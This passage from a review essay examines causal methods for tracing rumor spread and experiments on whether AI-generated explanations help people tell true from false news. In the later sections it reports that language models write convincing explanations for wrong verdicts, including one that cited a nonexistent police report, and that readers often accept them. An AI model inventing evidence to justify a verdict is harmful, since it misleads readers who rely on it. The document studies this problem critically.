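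Users shared 0.191% of the links they could see in their feeds and 0.025% of those that Facebook hid from them. Seeing a friend's post therefore made sharing about seven times as likely, which is strong evidence of influence, but about 13% of the sharing by people who could see the links would have happened anyway. When people shared a link without seeing the friend's post in their feed, they still tended to do so soon after the friend, at a median of 20 hours, compared with six hours for those who could see it. People who couldn't see the post were also more likely to share a link if several friends had shared it. Someone working only from timestamps and friendships would have mistaken much of this sharing for influence.

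These were ordinary links on a much younger Facebook, so the percentages may not apply to rumors today. The difficulty still applies, because friends have things in common. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, ask why someone might jump off a bridge after a friend did. He may have copied the friend, they may have become friends because both enjoy taking risks, or the bridge may have been collapsing.

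Shalizi and Thomas prove that observational data generally can't separate influence from shared traits that nobody recorded. Suppose residents of Eastbrook who distrust the utility tend to follow each other and to post warnings about the water. If Ana posts a warning, she probably distrusts the utility, so Ben, who follows her, probably does too. Ana's post therefore predicts Ben's, even if he never saw it. More data of the same kind won't help, so researchers must either record the trait or make strong assumptions about it.

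One proposed solution uses one-way relationships. If Ben follows Ana but she doesn't follow him, and her posts predict his better than his predict hers, this could suggest that she influences him. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found such an asymmetry, which can arise when the people being followed differ systematically from their followers. So even if CausalMamba's arrows had real directions, those directions alone would not establish influence.

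The best evidence that a particular reply spread a rumor would come from randomly hiding that reply from some users and comparing how many in each group shared the rumor. Such trials are rare. *Counterfactual Neural Temporal Point Process for Estimating Causal Influence of Misinformation* (2022) cites their cost and the ethical risks of running them on large platforms. Interference is another problem, because users who see the reply can pass it on to those it was hidden from.

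Without an experiment, researchers can look for a close comparison. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) studied the notes that X users write to correct misleading posts. They followed 40,078 posts with proposed notes. X attached notes to 6,757 of them, and the rest formed the comparison pool. For each post with an attached note, the researchers created a weighted average of posts from the pool whose views, likes, replies and reposts had followed the same course until the note was attached. They treated the difference after that as the effect of the note.

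Slaughter and colleagues measured actual sharing and estimate that a note reduced subsequent reposts by 46.1%. The reduction over a post's whole life was only 11.6%, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared. As a check, they pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier. An effect during that hour would have suggested that the method was wrong, and they found none. The comparison isn't perfect, since posts whose notes never won enough approval may differ in ways that their earlier popularity doesn't reveal. X had also run a randomized test, in which people chose to like or repost misinformation 25% to 34% less often when it carried a note.

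Even studies of this kind can conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one research team first estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61%, and later found no effect on engagement. Estimates vary this much even for a visible note that appears at a known time, so a claim that reply number 331 drove a rumor needs far more support than a graph.

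### Other recent causal models of rumors

Several newer systems are more explicit about their assumptions than CausalMamba, but they mostly predict attention or mood rather than whether a rumor is true. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Public Opinion Projection for Intervention Decision-Making*, point out that NOTEARS is hard to apply to posts spreading online because the posts change from one event to the next. In their model, arrows can only run forward in time, so cycles are impossible and no penalty is needed to prevent them.

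They also tested NOTEARS on simulated events in which they knew what had caused each post. NOTEARS found 99.9% of the causal links when a post's content resembled that of the post that triggered it, and none when the content was unrelated. Their own model found about 70% in both cases. This suggests that NOTEARS mostly detects similarity when applied to posts, even when it can fit the matrix $W$ freely.

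The model did much worse on real posts from Weibo. People reviewed 290 possible links between posts and judged half of them causal. The model's F1 score was 0.627, while calling every link causal would have scored 0.667. The reviewers agreed with only 51.6% of the links it called causal, about what guessing would achieve. The reviewers were themselves judging from the posts, so even a perfect score would show only that the model agreed with people's opinions about influence.

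Ren and colleagues then used their model to estimate what would have happened without an official response. For 11 events with a rumor rebuttal, they estimated that the rebuttal had increased attention to the event. Rebuttals may draw attention to rumors, but officials may also tend to rebut rumors that are already growing, in which case attention would have increased anyway. Ren and colleagues tried to correct for this selection, but acknowledge that their correction may not account for unmeasured causes.

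Rafiuddin and Sen (2026), in *C3T*, study how the mood of replies changes in conversations about rumors. They estimate, for example, that denials and evidence make later replies less negative. To estimate the effect of a denial, they have a model predict the mood of later replies with and without a denial in an earlier post. They assume that, given what the model observes of the conversation, the presence of a denial is effectively random. This assumption is doubtful if people post denials when they have heard news that isn't in the thread.

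Their training method also builds in part of the answer. For each post and each type of move, such as a denial, it adds the penalty

$$\ell = T\max(0,\,\gamma - \delta) + (1 - T)\,\beta\,\delta$$

where $T$ is 1 if the post contains the move and 0 if it doesn't, and $\delta$ measures how much the prediction changes when the researchers switch the move on or off. For a post that does contain a denial, the model incurs a penalty whenever the denial makes less difference than $\gamma$. Training therefore pushes the model to find some effect, whether or not there was one. The formula doesn't dictate the direction, so the estimate that denials reduce negativity could still be informative.

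C3T can also pick out the earlier message that supposedly caused a reply's mood. It learns to do this from annotators' judgments, and a high score means that its answers match theirs. Like the journalists in the CMA-R experiment, the annotators judged how plausible an explanation was. They didn't ask the people who wrote the replies what had prompted them, and those people might not have known.

*Estimating Online Influence Needs Causal Modeling!* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2025) also uses experts as a standard. Its model estimates how engagement with misinformation would change if related Google searches surged earlier, later or less strongly. For 492 social media users, its estimates of influence agreed closely with an expert-based measure. The model assumes that searches affect engagement only through observable steps, such as greater exposure. But a warehouse fire would make people both search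 for "Eastbrook water" and share rumors about it, so searches could surge before sharing does without causing it. Tian and Rizoiu acknowledge that they can't fully verify their assumptions.

### Can a feature of a post make its claim false?

Other researchers use causal methods to stop detectors from learning shortcuts, an approach they call causal debiasing. They start from the idea that a confounder, or common cause, can link a feature to a label even though neither affects the other. In the Eastbrook case, the old poisoned-water hoax linked "tap water" to the label "false".

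One remedy is back-door adjustment, which *Fair Deepfake Detectors Can Generalize* (2025) describes as dividing the data according to the values of the confounder. For the phrase "tap water", the calculation is

$$P(\text{false} \mid do(\text{phrase})) = \sum_c P(\text{false} \mid \text{phrase}, c)\,P(c)$$

where $c$ says whether a post dates from the week of the hoax, and $do$ means adding the phrase deliberately instead of just observing it. Suppose the training data has 100 posts with the phrase. Ninety are from the hoax week, and 90% of those are false. The other ten are from ordinary weeks, and 20% of those are false. A detector that ignores the date will learn that 83% of posts with the phrase are false. But if only 10% of all posts come from the hoax week, the adjusted figure is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 27%.

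The adjusted figure is a better guide to how a detector should treat the phrase in a new event, but calculating it required someone to realize that the hoax week mattered and record which posts came from it. *MuPlon* (2025), a system for verifying claims against evidence, treats data noise and biases in general as the confounder, and these are much harder to measure. In its causal model, the claim and evidence affect the label through an intermediate variable. Front-door adjustment can use such a variable to correct for an unmeasured confounder, but only if the variable carries all of the claim and evidence's influence on the label and the confounder doesn't affect the variable directly. Developers can draw a diagram that meets these conditions, but it is difficult to check whether a neural network meets them.

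Despite the notation, the 27% doesn't mean that the phrase makes claims false. Changing "tap water" to "drinking water" in the Eastbrook post wouldn't affect whether the water was contaminated. The causation may even run the other way, since people who invent a story choose words that will make it spread. Debiasing can improve the detector's accuracy on new events, and developers can test this by keeping whole events out of the training data. A good result would show that the detector relies less on a shortcut, but it wouldn't make an explanation of its verdict more faithful.

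*The Paradigm Shift* (2026), a survey of fake-news detectors that analyze text and images, says that current models learn what usually accompanies fake news instead of what proves a particular claim false. It recommends training them on altered examples, such as a fake story with its photograph replaced by a neutral one. Researchers could use the same idea as a test in Eastbrook by leaving the resident's post alone and changing the utility's notice to report contaminated samples. A detector that relies on the notice should change its verdict, while one that relies on the words "tap water" will still label the post false.

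## Do explanations help ordinary readers tell true from false?

Researchers usually test whether explanations help readers by showing people a mix of true and false claims and counting how many they judge correctly. Without a comparison group that sees only the verdict, researchers may credit the explanation with an improvement that the verdict caused.

### How accuracy can rise while readers catch fewer mistakes

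Suppose a detector labels 100 claims true or false and gets 80 right. Readers who see only the verdicts accept 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Adding explanations raises those rates to 95% and 85%.

| | Verdict alone | Verdict and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong verdicts rejected (of 20) | 6 | 3 |
| Claims judged correctly (of 100) | 78 | 79 |

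If a detector judges 80 of 100 claims correctly, a paper could truthfully report that explanations raised readers' accuracy from 78% to 79%, even if readers caught only three of the detector's 20 mistakes with explanations and six without them. The explanations would have made readers more likely to accept any verdict, especially a wrong one, and accuracy would have risen only because right verdicts were four times as common as wrong ones.

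With a worse detector, the same explanations would make readers less accurate. If it got only 60 of the 100 claims right and readers kept the same habits, they would judge 66 claims correctly with the verdict alone and 63 with explanations. In this example, explanations help only if the detector is right more than 75% of the time. Every detector that Wu and Hooi tested on unseen events was right less than half the time, though each had more than two labels to choose from.

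Researchers also have to separate discernment from general skepticism. Someone who disbelieves everything will catch every false claim but also reject every true one. Many experiments therefore report the difference between how people respond to true and false items. If an explanation lowers belief in real and fake stories by the same amount, it hasn't helped readers tell them apart.

### What a verdict does by itself

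A verdict can change people's minds even when it comes with no explanation. In *User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection* (Tafur and Sarkar, 2023), 40 people each judged 40 short news articles, half of them fake. Half of the articles came with a label from a simulated detector that was right 70% of the time. People correctly judged 60.5% of the unlabeled articles and 68% of the labeled ones.

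The average combines a large benefit from correct labels with a large harm from wrong ones. People were right 78.9% of the time when the label was correct but only 42.5% of the time when it was wrong, which was worse than having no label. At these rates, labels do more good than harm as long as the detector is right at least half the time. But if people had accepted every label, they would have scored 70%, slightly better than they did. To be useful, an explanation would have to help people accept more of the correct labels or reject more of the wrong ones, and preferably both.

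### Adding an explanation to the verdict

Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, tested explanations from a working detector. Participants went through a queue of news stories, half of them fake, and chose 12 to share as true. One group had no help, and another could open the detector's verdict and its confidence. A third group could also see the detector's explanations: colored keywords, the most important sentences from related articles, and charts of how much each article and its source contributed. The researchers arranged the queue so that one verdict in four was wrong.

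In the group without help, 68.4% of the stories people shared were true, compared with about 75% in the group with explanations. This difference was on the edge of statistical significance. The verdict-only group fell in between, and the group with explanations did not do significantly better than it. With fewer than 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points. But people could also have reached 75% by ignoring the explanations and sharing only stories that the detector labeled true.

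Other groups saw only some of the explanations. People agreed with the detector about 70% of the time in most groups, but only 51% in the group that saw just the colored keywords. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that this loss of trust was appropriate, because the coloring showed that the detector was reacting to isolated words. The group had learned something about the detector, since 63.5% of them mentioned the importance of keywords in their comments, compared with 17.9% of those who saw only the verdict.

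It is doubtful that this helped them. Someone who judged every story correctly would have agreed with the detector about 75% of the time, and someone who tossed a coin would have agreed about 50% of the time. The measure also counted verdicts that participants never opened as disagreements, and this group used the detector less than the group with all the explanations. The coloring may have helped people reject bad verdicts or just made them less willing to use the detector.

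Participants also showed little overtrust in the detector for explanations to prevent. When asked afterwards how accurate it had been, the groups gave average estimates between 46% and 59%, while its true accuracy was 75%. People who saw explanations were not significantly better at predicting the detector's next verdict than those who saw only its verdicts, although Yang and colleagues had found such a benefit with XFake.

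The way an explanation is presented may matter as much as its content. In *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, Lim and Perrault (2023) showed 180 people 12 political headlines, each labelled "true" or "false". They told participants that the labels came from an automated fact-checker. One group saw only the labels. Five other groups also saw an explanation in the style of LIME, SHAP, attention weights, social media comments or extracts from news articles. Lim and Perrault scored each person's agreement with the labels from 1 to 4.

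Only the SHAP group agreed significantly more than the label-only group, averaging 3.49 against 3.24. The attention group averaged 3.21, even though the researchers had designed the LIME, SHAP and attention displays to give the same words the same weights. But the SHAP display showed which label each word favored, while the attention display used a single shade. Lim and Perrault suggest that this made SHAP more visually striking and so more convincing.

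None of the five explanations changed people's willingness to share the headlines. People in the LIME and SHAP groups varied less in how much they agreed with the labels, which Lim and Perrault interpret as a sign that they relied on the explanations. Another possible reason is that average scores were close to the maximum of 4, which left less room for people to differ.

These results are uncertain because each group had only 30 people, but the scoring is a bigger problem. Lim and Perrault call their measure agreement with the fact-checker, but they calculated it by comparing people's answers with the truth. The two are the same only if every label was right, and in such an experiment a more persuasive display will always look better.

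### Effects on sharing

In *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) asked a much larger sample of 1,473 Americans how likely they would be to share 20 headlines, on a scale from 1 to 6. One group saw no warnings. Another saw a warning on every false headline, supposedly from a system that combined AI with ratings by ordinary people. A third saw the same warnings with an explanation of how the system worked.

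Without warnings, people rated themselves only 0.27 points more likely to share true headlines than false ones. Warnings widened the gap by about 0.14 points, and warnings with explanations widened it by about 0.22. By these figures, adding explanations increased the effect of the warnings by about 60%, although Epstein and colleagues say it roughly doubled the effect. The difference between the two kinds of warning was not statistically significant, and they acknowledge that a firm answer would need a larger study.

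The explanation had the same text on every warning. It gave readers some information about whether to believe the system in general, but none about why a particular headline was false. It didn't increase readers' trust in the warnings either.

Many participants apparently paid little attention. When asked later what they had seen, people who had received warnings without explanations were more likely to wrongly remember a warning with an explanation than to correctly remember one without. Epstein and colleagues point out that people are probably more attentive in a survey than when scrolling through social media, so explanations may go unnoticed even more often there.

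They also found signs that explanations worked better for people who were older, more conservative or less educated, or who did worse on a test of reflective thinking. Comparing several groups makes chance findings more likely, so these differences would need confirmation before a platform used them to decide who sees explanations.

### Making people more skeptical of everything

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Matters*, ran three experiments with a total of 2,692 people. Participants rated the accuracy of 24 news stories about COVID-19, half of them fake, on a scale from 1 to 7. All of the fake stories and none of the real ones carried a warning that an AI system disputed the story. Some participants saw only the warnings, while others also saw a bar chart below each warning, showing scores from 1 to 5 for the story's content, source and user comments.

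In the first experiment, blue bars showed how credible each factor was. People who saw these charts rated the fake stories about as accurate as the warning-only group did, but they gave lower ratings to the real stories, which had no charts. The AI had flagged every fake story, but Seo and colleagues suggest that people learned from the charts to consider sources and comments, and then began looking for fake stories it had missed.

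The second experiment added red charts that scored how false each factor was. The table shows the average results.

| | Warning only | Blue "credible" charts | Red "false" charts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy rating of fake stories | 3.17 | 3.22 | 2.89 |
| Accuracy rating of real stories | 5.48 | 5.41 | 5.33 |
| Gap between real and fake | 2.31 | 2.19 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI system | 5.49 | 4.98 | 5.18 |

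The red charts reduced belief in fake news, as Seo and colleagues conclude, but ratings of real news also fell by 0.15 points, a drop that just missed statistical significance. The gap between real and fake stories grew by only 0.13 points compared with the warning alone, and the researchers found no significant difference between the charts' effects on real and fake stories. The charts may therefore have made people slightly more skeptical of real and fake news alike.

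People shown the red charts were probably responding to the color and the word "false" rather than to the scores. Seo and colleagues used the same sets of numbers, such as 1, 2 and 4, for credibility in the blue charts and falsity in the red ones. Two of those three scores are below average, which counts against a story if they measure credibility but in its favor if they measure falsity. Anyone going by the numbers would therefore have believed the fake stories more with red charts than with blue ones, but participants believed them less.

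The researchers also assigned the scores arbitrarily, so Twitter might score 1 as a source for one story and 5 for another. They acknowledge that this may have led participants to question the explanations.

Before one half of the stories in the third experiment, participants read that the system was fairly reliable, and before the other half, that it would probably make many mistakes. It was equally accurate in both halves. When the system was described as reliable, participants rated real stories higher (5.68 rather than 5.35) and fake ones about the same (2.14 rather than 2.16). This widened the gap between real and fake stories by 0.35 points, more than twice as much as the red charts did. A simple statement about reliability seems to have been more useful than a chart for each story.

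In all three experiments, people trusted the system most when they saw only the warnings. Seo and colleagues suggest this was because the warnings resembled Facebook's and so felt familiar. Another possible reason is that the invented charts made an otherwise plausible warning less convincing. Less trust could be good if it reflected a real weakness in the detector, but these warnings were never wrong.

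### When two explanations agree or conflict

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) report much larger effects in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model, write two explanations for each claim in a set from PolitiFact. The content explanation covered the claim's wording, such as the sensational phrase "dropping dead". The social explanation covered the speaker and the setting, such as a politician's record of accuracy or the informality of a radio interview.

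In their first study, 213 people judged eight claims about COVID-19. Those who received explanations judged each claim before and after reading them.

| Help received | Claims judged correctly |
| --- | --- |
| None | 58% |
| Content explanation | 73% |
| Social explanation | 71% |
| Both, in agreement | 85% |
| Both, in conflict | 61% |

Gong and colleagues conclude that explanations generally help people detect misinformation, and that agreement between explanations is critical. The researchers showed no separate verdicts so that they could measure the effect of the explanations alone, but each explanation argued that the claim was true or that it was false. People who read a single explanation had to pass a screening question about which of the two it favored. They had in effect received a verdict, while the control group had received neither a verdict nor an explanation.

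The 15-point gain from content explanations could therefore come entirely from the verdict they implied. In Tafur and Sarkar's experiment, people were 18 points more accurate when they saw a correct label without reasons than when they saw no label. Gong and colleagues would have needed a group that saw only "true" or "false" to show that the reasons added anything.

It is also hard to tell whether readers benefit because two explanations agree or because both are correct. If one explanation supports a claim and the other disputes it, one of them must be wrong, and a reader who picks between them at random will be right half the time. If they agree, they are either both correct or both wrong. A reader who sees two correct explanations should do well even if agreement itself makes no difference.

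It therefore matters how often the agreeing explanations were right, but Gong and colleagues don't report this for the claims they used. They let GPT-4o decide which side to argue instead of assigning right and wrong explanations to the groups, and the prompts printed in the paper don't give the model the answer. All three agreeing pairs printed as examples are right. In the larger pool of claims, however, the model's overall verdict was right for only 44% of those with agreeing explanations, compared with 87% of those with conflicting ones. The two figures look swapped, but reversing them would fit the reported overall accuracy of 67% less well.

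If the claims in the study had been typical of that pool, people who followed the agreeing explanations would have scored about 44% instead of 85%. So either the selected claims had unusually accurate explanations, or people did well for some other reason.

Each person judged eight claims. The 41 people who saw agreeing explanations scored 85.06% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.02. Those figures are only possible if 33 people got seven claims right and the other eight people got six right, so nobody got all eight claims right. Scores varied much more in the control group, where the standard deviation was 18.44.

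Perhaps the explanations were right about seven claims and wrong about one, and people followed nearly all of them. In that case, the best score in the study would hide overreliance on the one wrong pair. Or perhaps seven claims were easy and one was hard. Each claim had only one pair of explanations, which either agreed or conflicted, so the two groups must have judged different claims, and one set may have been easier.

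Gong and colleagues also report that participants in every group were reluctant to change their first answers, which is hard to reconcile with a large effect. If the people who saw agreeing explanations had started at the control group's 58% accuracy, they would have had to change at least 27% of their answers to reach 85%. The paper doesn't report how accurate the first answers were, so it's unclear how much people improved after reading.

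In the second study, 231 people read one explanation, judged the claim, then read the other explanation and judged the claim again. The study covered politics as well as COVID-19. Accuracy was between 69% and 78% when the explanations agreed, but 22% to 35% when they conflicted. Without explanations, people scored 48% on COVID-19 and 56% on politics.

Confusion alone should push scores toward 50%, since people had only two answers to choose from. Following the latest explanation doesn't account for the low scores either. Some people read the content explanation first and others read the social one first. If everyone had followed the last explanation they read, one group would have been right and the other wrong about each claim with conflicting explanations, so the two groups' scores would have added up to 100%. They added up to only 67% for COVID-19 and 51% for politics. The same objection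 applies to following the first explanation. This reasoning assumes that both groups judged the same claims, as the design implies. People may tend to get these claims wrong anyway, or the wrong explanations may have been more convincing than the right ones.

The first study also gives a reason to distrust satisfaction surveys. On a 7-point scale, people rated the usefulness of conflicting explanations at 4.84, higher than a content explanation alone (4.39) or a social explanation alone (4.55). Yet they judged only 61% of claims correctly with conflicting explanations, compared with more than 70% with a single explanation.

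### Why the results differ

The five studies use the word "explanation" for very different things, and their designs can answer different questions.

| Study | Source of the explanations | Could the AI be wrong? | Verdict-only group? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mohseni and colleagues | A working detector | Yes, 25% of the time | Yes |
| Epstein and colleagues | One text by the researchers, used for every warning | No | Yes |
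| Lim and Perrault | Mock-ups by the researchers | Apparently not | Yes |
| Seo and colleagues | Charts with arbitrary scores | No | Yes |
| Gong and colleagues | GPT-4o, with some edits by the researchers | Yes, but how often is unclear | No |

Inventing the explanations gives researchers more control. Lim and Perrault could give the same words the same weights in three displays, which real tools would rarely do. But invented explanations can't show whether real ones contain useful information about a verdict. A highlight on "tap water" in the Eastbrook post could alert a careful reader to a weak verdict, but arbitrary scores provide no such clue.

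An experiment can't show whether explanations make readers miss a system's mistakes if the system is never wrong. If all 100 verdicts in the earlier example had been right, readers' accuracy would have risen from 90% to 95% with explanations. The experiment would have looked like a success, without revealing that the same explanations halve the number of mistakes readers catch. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that in their experiment, accepting the warnings more often was the same as becoming more discerning, and that a real system should aim for trust that matches its accuracy. Other researchers have therefore built experiments around wrong verdicts.

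The studies also measure different outcomes. People may believe a label and still share the post because it is funny or supports their side. Lim and Perrault found higher agreement with SHAP but no change in willingness to share. Mohseni and colleagues asked people to find true stories to share and let them skip any they were unsure about, so their results are weak evidence of what someone would do with a doubtful post in a feed.

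Of the five studies, only the one by Mohseni and colleagues combined a working detector, a realistic number of errors and a group that saw only the verdict, so its result deserves the most weight, though the groups were small. It tested keywords and charts from a detector built by 2020, not the fluent paragraphs that language models now write. Gong and colleagues tested such paragraphs but had no verdict-only group, so their large gains don't show that today's explanations work better than the older displays.

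### How people work with AI on other tasks

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments on other tasks. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

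*AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a newer analysis that AI agents update by finding papers and extracting their results. Across the 420 papers in its latest run, people working with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. This result is compatible with the earlier one, since help from an AI can improve people's work without making it as good as the AI's own. The averages cover many kinds of tasks and don't isolate the effect of explanations.

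The fake-news experiments show much the same pattern. Tafur and Sarkar's participants scored 60.5% on their own and 68% with labels from a detector that was right 70% of the time. In Mohseni and colleagues' study, the share of true stories rose from 68.4% to 75% when people had the detector and its explanations, but they could have reached 75% by following the detector alone.

To be more accurate than a detector, readers have to reject more of its wrong labels than its right ones. Tafur and Sarkar's participants each saw 14 right labels and six wrong ones. On average, they rejected about three of the right labels and two and a half of the wrong ones, so they were slightly less accurate than the detector. Explanations could help readers do better than the detector, but only if readers find them less convincing when the label is wrong.

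## What happens when the explanation supports a wrong verdict?

Suppose the water in Eastbrook is contaminated, but the detector labels the warning false, and a language model justifies the label by citing clean samples taken before the fire. Researchers have tested in several experiments whether readers notice this kind of mistake.

### Explanations compared with source passages

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied explanations by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They used 200 claims, half of them true, from a dataset whose contributors write claims from Wikipedia pages and try to fool other people with them. Checking each claim took at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

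Eighty crowdworkers, split into five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had retrieved. A third saw a short explanation, including a verdict, that GPT-3.5 had written from those paragraphs. The fourth saw a pair of opposing explanations, and the fifth saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation.

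People judged 59% of the claims correctly without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. Reading the explanation took 1.0 minute per claim, compared with 2.5 minutes for the passages. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims, so people would have done slightly better by accepting all of them.

The averages also don't show the large difference between right and wrong explanations. This table divides the claims by whether GPT-3.5's single explanation gave the right verdict, and it uses the same division for groups that never saw that explanation.

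| What people saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. They accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts and spent about as long on these claims as on the others. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic.

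The claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong were also harder for people, and even those shown the passages judged only 54% of them correctly. The fairest measure of the harm is therefore the 19-point gap between people shown passages and people shown explanations on the same claims. This estimate is rough because each person saw only four or five wrong explanations on average. Some of the harm may also come from the verdict itself, since no group saw only the verdict.

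### Arguing both sides, or adding the sources

Si and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this overreliance. In one, people saw GPT-3.5's arguments for and against the claim side by side. This raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when it was right. For a model that is right 78% of the time, those rates average about 69%, below the 73% for passages.

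People who saw both arguments no longer had a verdict to follow, and they often chose the argument that seemed stronger. GPT-3.5 could write a good argument for the wrong side. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. The supporting argument repeated the ranking, while the opposing one correctly put Torre fifth. A reader without the sources could not tell which ranking was wrong.

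GPT-3.5 sometimes produced a bad argument for a wrong verdict, which gave readers a clue that the verdict was wrong. When asked to refute the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, it wrote that the planet's 14 known moons contradicted the claim.

The other approach was to show people the passages and the explanation together. Their accuracy was 87% when the explanation was right and 43% when it was wrong, or about 77% overall. Si and colleagues conclude that the combination offers no benefit over passages alone, because none of the improvements was statistically significant. But 77% would be the best result of the five groups, and with 16 people in each group, a gain of a few points could easily have failed to reach significance.

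The combination saved no time, with people taking 2.7 minutes per claim. They also accepted 57% of the wrong verdicts, even though they could see the evidence. When they rejected one, they usually relied on the passages.

### How accurate does the model have to be?

Compared with passages, explanations improved accuracy by 8 points when they were right and reduced it by 19 points when they were wrong. Which kind of help is better on average therefore depends on how often the model is right. If $p$ is the share of right verdicts, the two are equally good when

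$$0.87p + 0.35(1-p) = 0.79p + 0.54(1-p)$$

This simplifies to $0.08p = 0.19(1-p)$, so $p = 0.19/0.27$, or about 70%. If people kept behaving as they did in the experiment, explanations would be better with any model more accurate than that.

| Model's accuracy | People's accuracy with explanations | People's accuracy with passages | Wrong verdicts accepted per 1,000 claims, with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
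| 60% | 66% | 69% | 260 |
| 78% | 76% | 74% | 143 |
| 95% | 84% | 78% | 33 |

If the model were right 95% of the time, people would judge 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with passages. Those reading explanations would accept far fewer wrong verdicts in total, but only because the model would make fewer mistakes. They would still miss 65% of them.

If the system's verdicts were 95% accurate, people would reject right verdicts more often than they accepted wrong ones. For every 1,000 claims, they would reject 124 right verdicts and accept 33 wrong ones. Judged only by average accuracy, the explanations would not be persuasive enough, because someone who accepted every verdict would score 95%. But the two kinds of mistake can differ greatly in the harm they do. A resident who wrongly believes that contaminated water is safe may fall ill, while one who wrongly doubts that clean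 water is safe may only buy some bottled water.

The 70% threshold is very uncertain. With so few people per group, the 8-point benefit has a standard error of about 5 points. The threshold would be 86% if the true benefit were 3 points and 59% if it were 13 points.

### Would people respond to a better model in the same way?

The calculation assumes that people would accept the same share of right and wrong verdicts from a better model. There are several reasons to doubt this.

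A better model's mistakes may be harder to spot, because it probably contradicts itself less often. Si and colleagues' participants had noticed a self-contradiction in 41% of the cases where they rejected a wrong explanation. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false a claim about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave facts that confirmed the claim. If participants had accepted the wrong verdict in all the cases where they noticed a contradiction, their accuracy on wrong explanations would have been about 21% instead of 35%. The threshold would then rise to about 81%, although people's average accuracy with a 95% accurate model would still be 84%.

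People may also come to trust a model that is usually right. They would then accept more of its correct verdicts, and probably more of its wrong ones too.

A better model may also make most of its remaining mistakes on claims that are hard to check. In the experiment, GPT-3.5 was right 80% of the time when the retrieved passages contained all the necessary evidence and 68% of the time when they didn't. All the claims came from Wikipedia, so the evidence existed somewhere, but it may not exist for a new rumor.

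Tests on rumors show a similar weakness. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on about 20,000 Chinese claims, mostly without web search. GPT-4o, the best model overall, was correct on about 86% of claims from before its training data ended, but only 76% of later ones. Across 11 models, accuracy averaged 83% on claims about culture and 69% on those about disasters. Current models would very likely do better, especially with web search, but a model's overall accuracy may still overstate how well it judges rumors about a disaster that has just happened.

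Two experiments from 2026 had different results. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers about documents. They had either the full document, passages from a keyword search, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages judged about as well as those with the full document, and more quickly. People with the explanations were also quick, but they relied on them too much and were less accurate. This problem seemed worse when the answers were long. The findings broadly match those of Si and colleagues.

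*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a better result on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI's answers were right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw an explanation by a language model scored 72.5%. With explanations, people accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers but found the right answer to only 47.5% of the questions it got wrong. Both figures were the highest for any form of help in the study.

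This result shows that explanations don't always make people worse at catching errors, but it may not apply to rumors. An LSAT question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check an explanation's reasoning against the question. A resident of Eastbrook can't check a statement about water samples by rereading the original post.

### How often are the explanations themselves flawed?

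One Chinese rumor in the CANDY dataset was that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. The police found that no such crime had taken place. A language model nevertheless classified the story as not a rumor, and its explanation cited a police report and a local government confirmation that did not exist.

To find out how common such problems are, Guo and colleagues had annotators check 22,000 explanations from 11 models against published evidence. The annotators found flaws in 4,891 (22%). Of these, 4,463 accompanied a wrong verdict and 428 a right one.

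Of the 4,891 flawed explanations, 4,463 (91.2%) came with wrong verdicts. The paper mistakenly describes this figure as the share of wrong verdicts that came with flawed explanations. Calculating that share would require the total number of wrong verdicts in the sample, which the paper doesn't give. If the models were right about 75% of the time, there would have been 5,500 wrong verdicts, and about 81% of them would have had flawed explanations, compared with fewer than 3% of the right verdicts.

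Flaws in an explanation are therefore a strong warning sign of a wrong verdict, and a reader who could spot them would catch most wrong verdicts. The table shows the flaws found in explanations for wrong verdicts.

| Main flaw | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Invented facts | 35% |
| Facts that conflict with the real world | 28% |
| Conclusions drawn from overly broad reasoning | 15% |
| Too cautious or vague to be useful | 10% |
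| Misreading of the claim or its context | 7% |
| Self-contradiction | 5% |

A careful reader could notice a self-contradiction or a misread claim from the text alone, but these make up only 12% of the total. Almost two-thirds of the explanations had a factual error, which readers could spot only if they already knew the facts or looked them up. In the Jilin case, a reader would have had to find out that the police report didn't exist.

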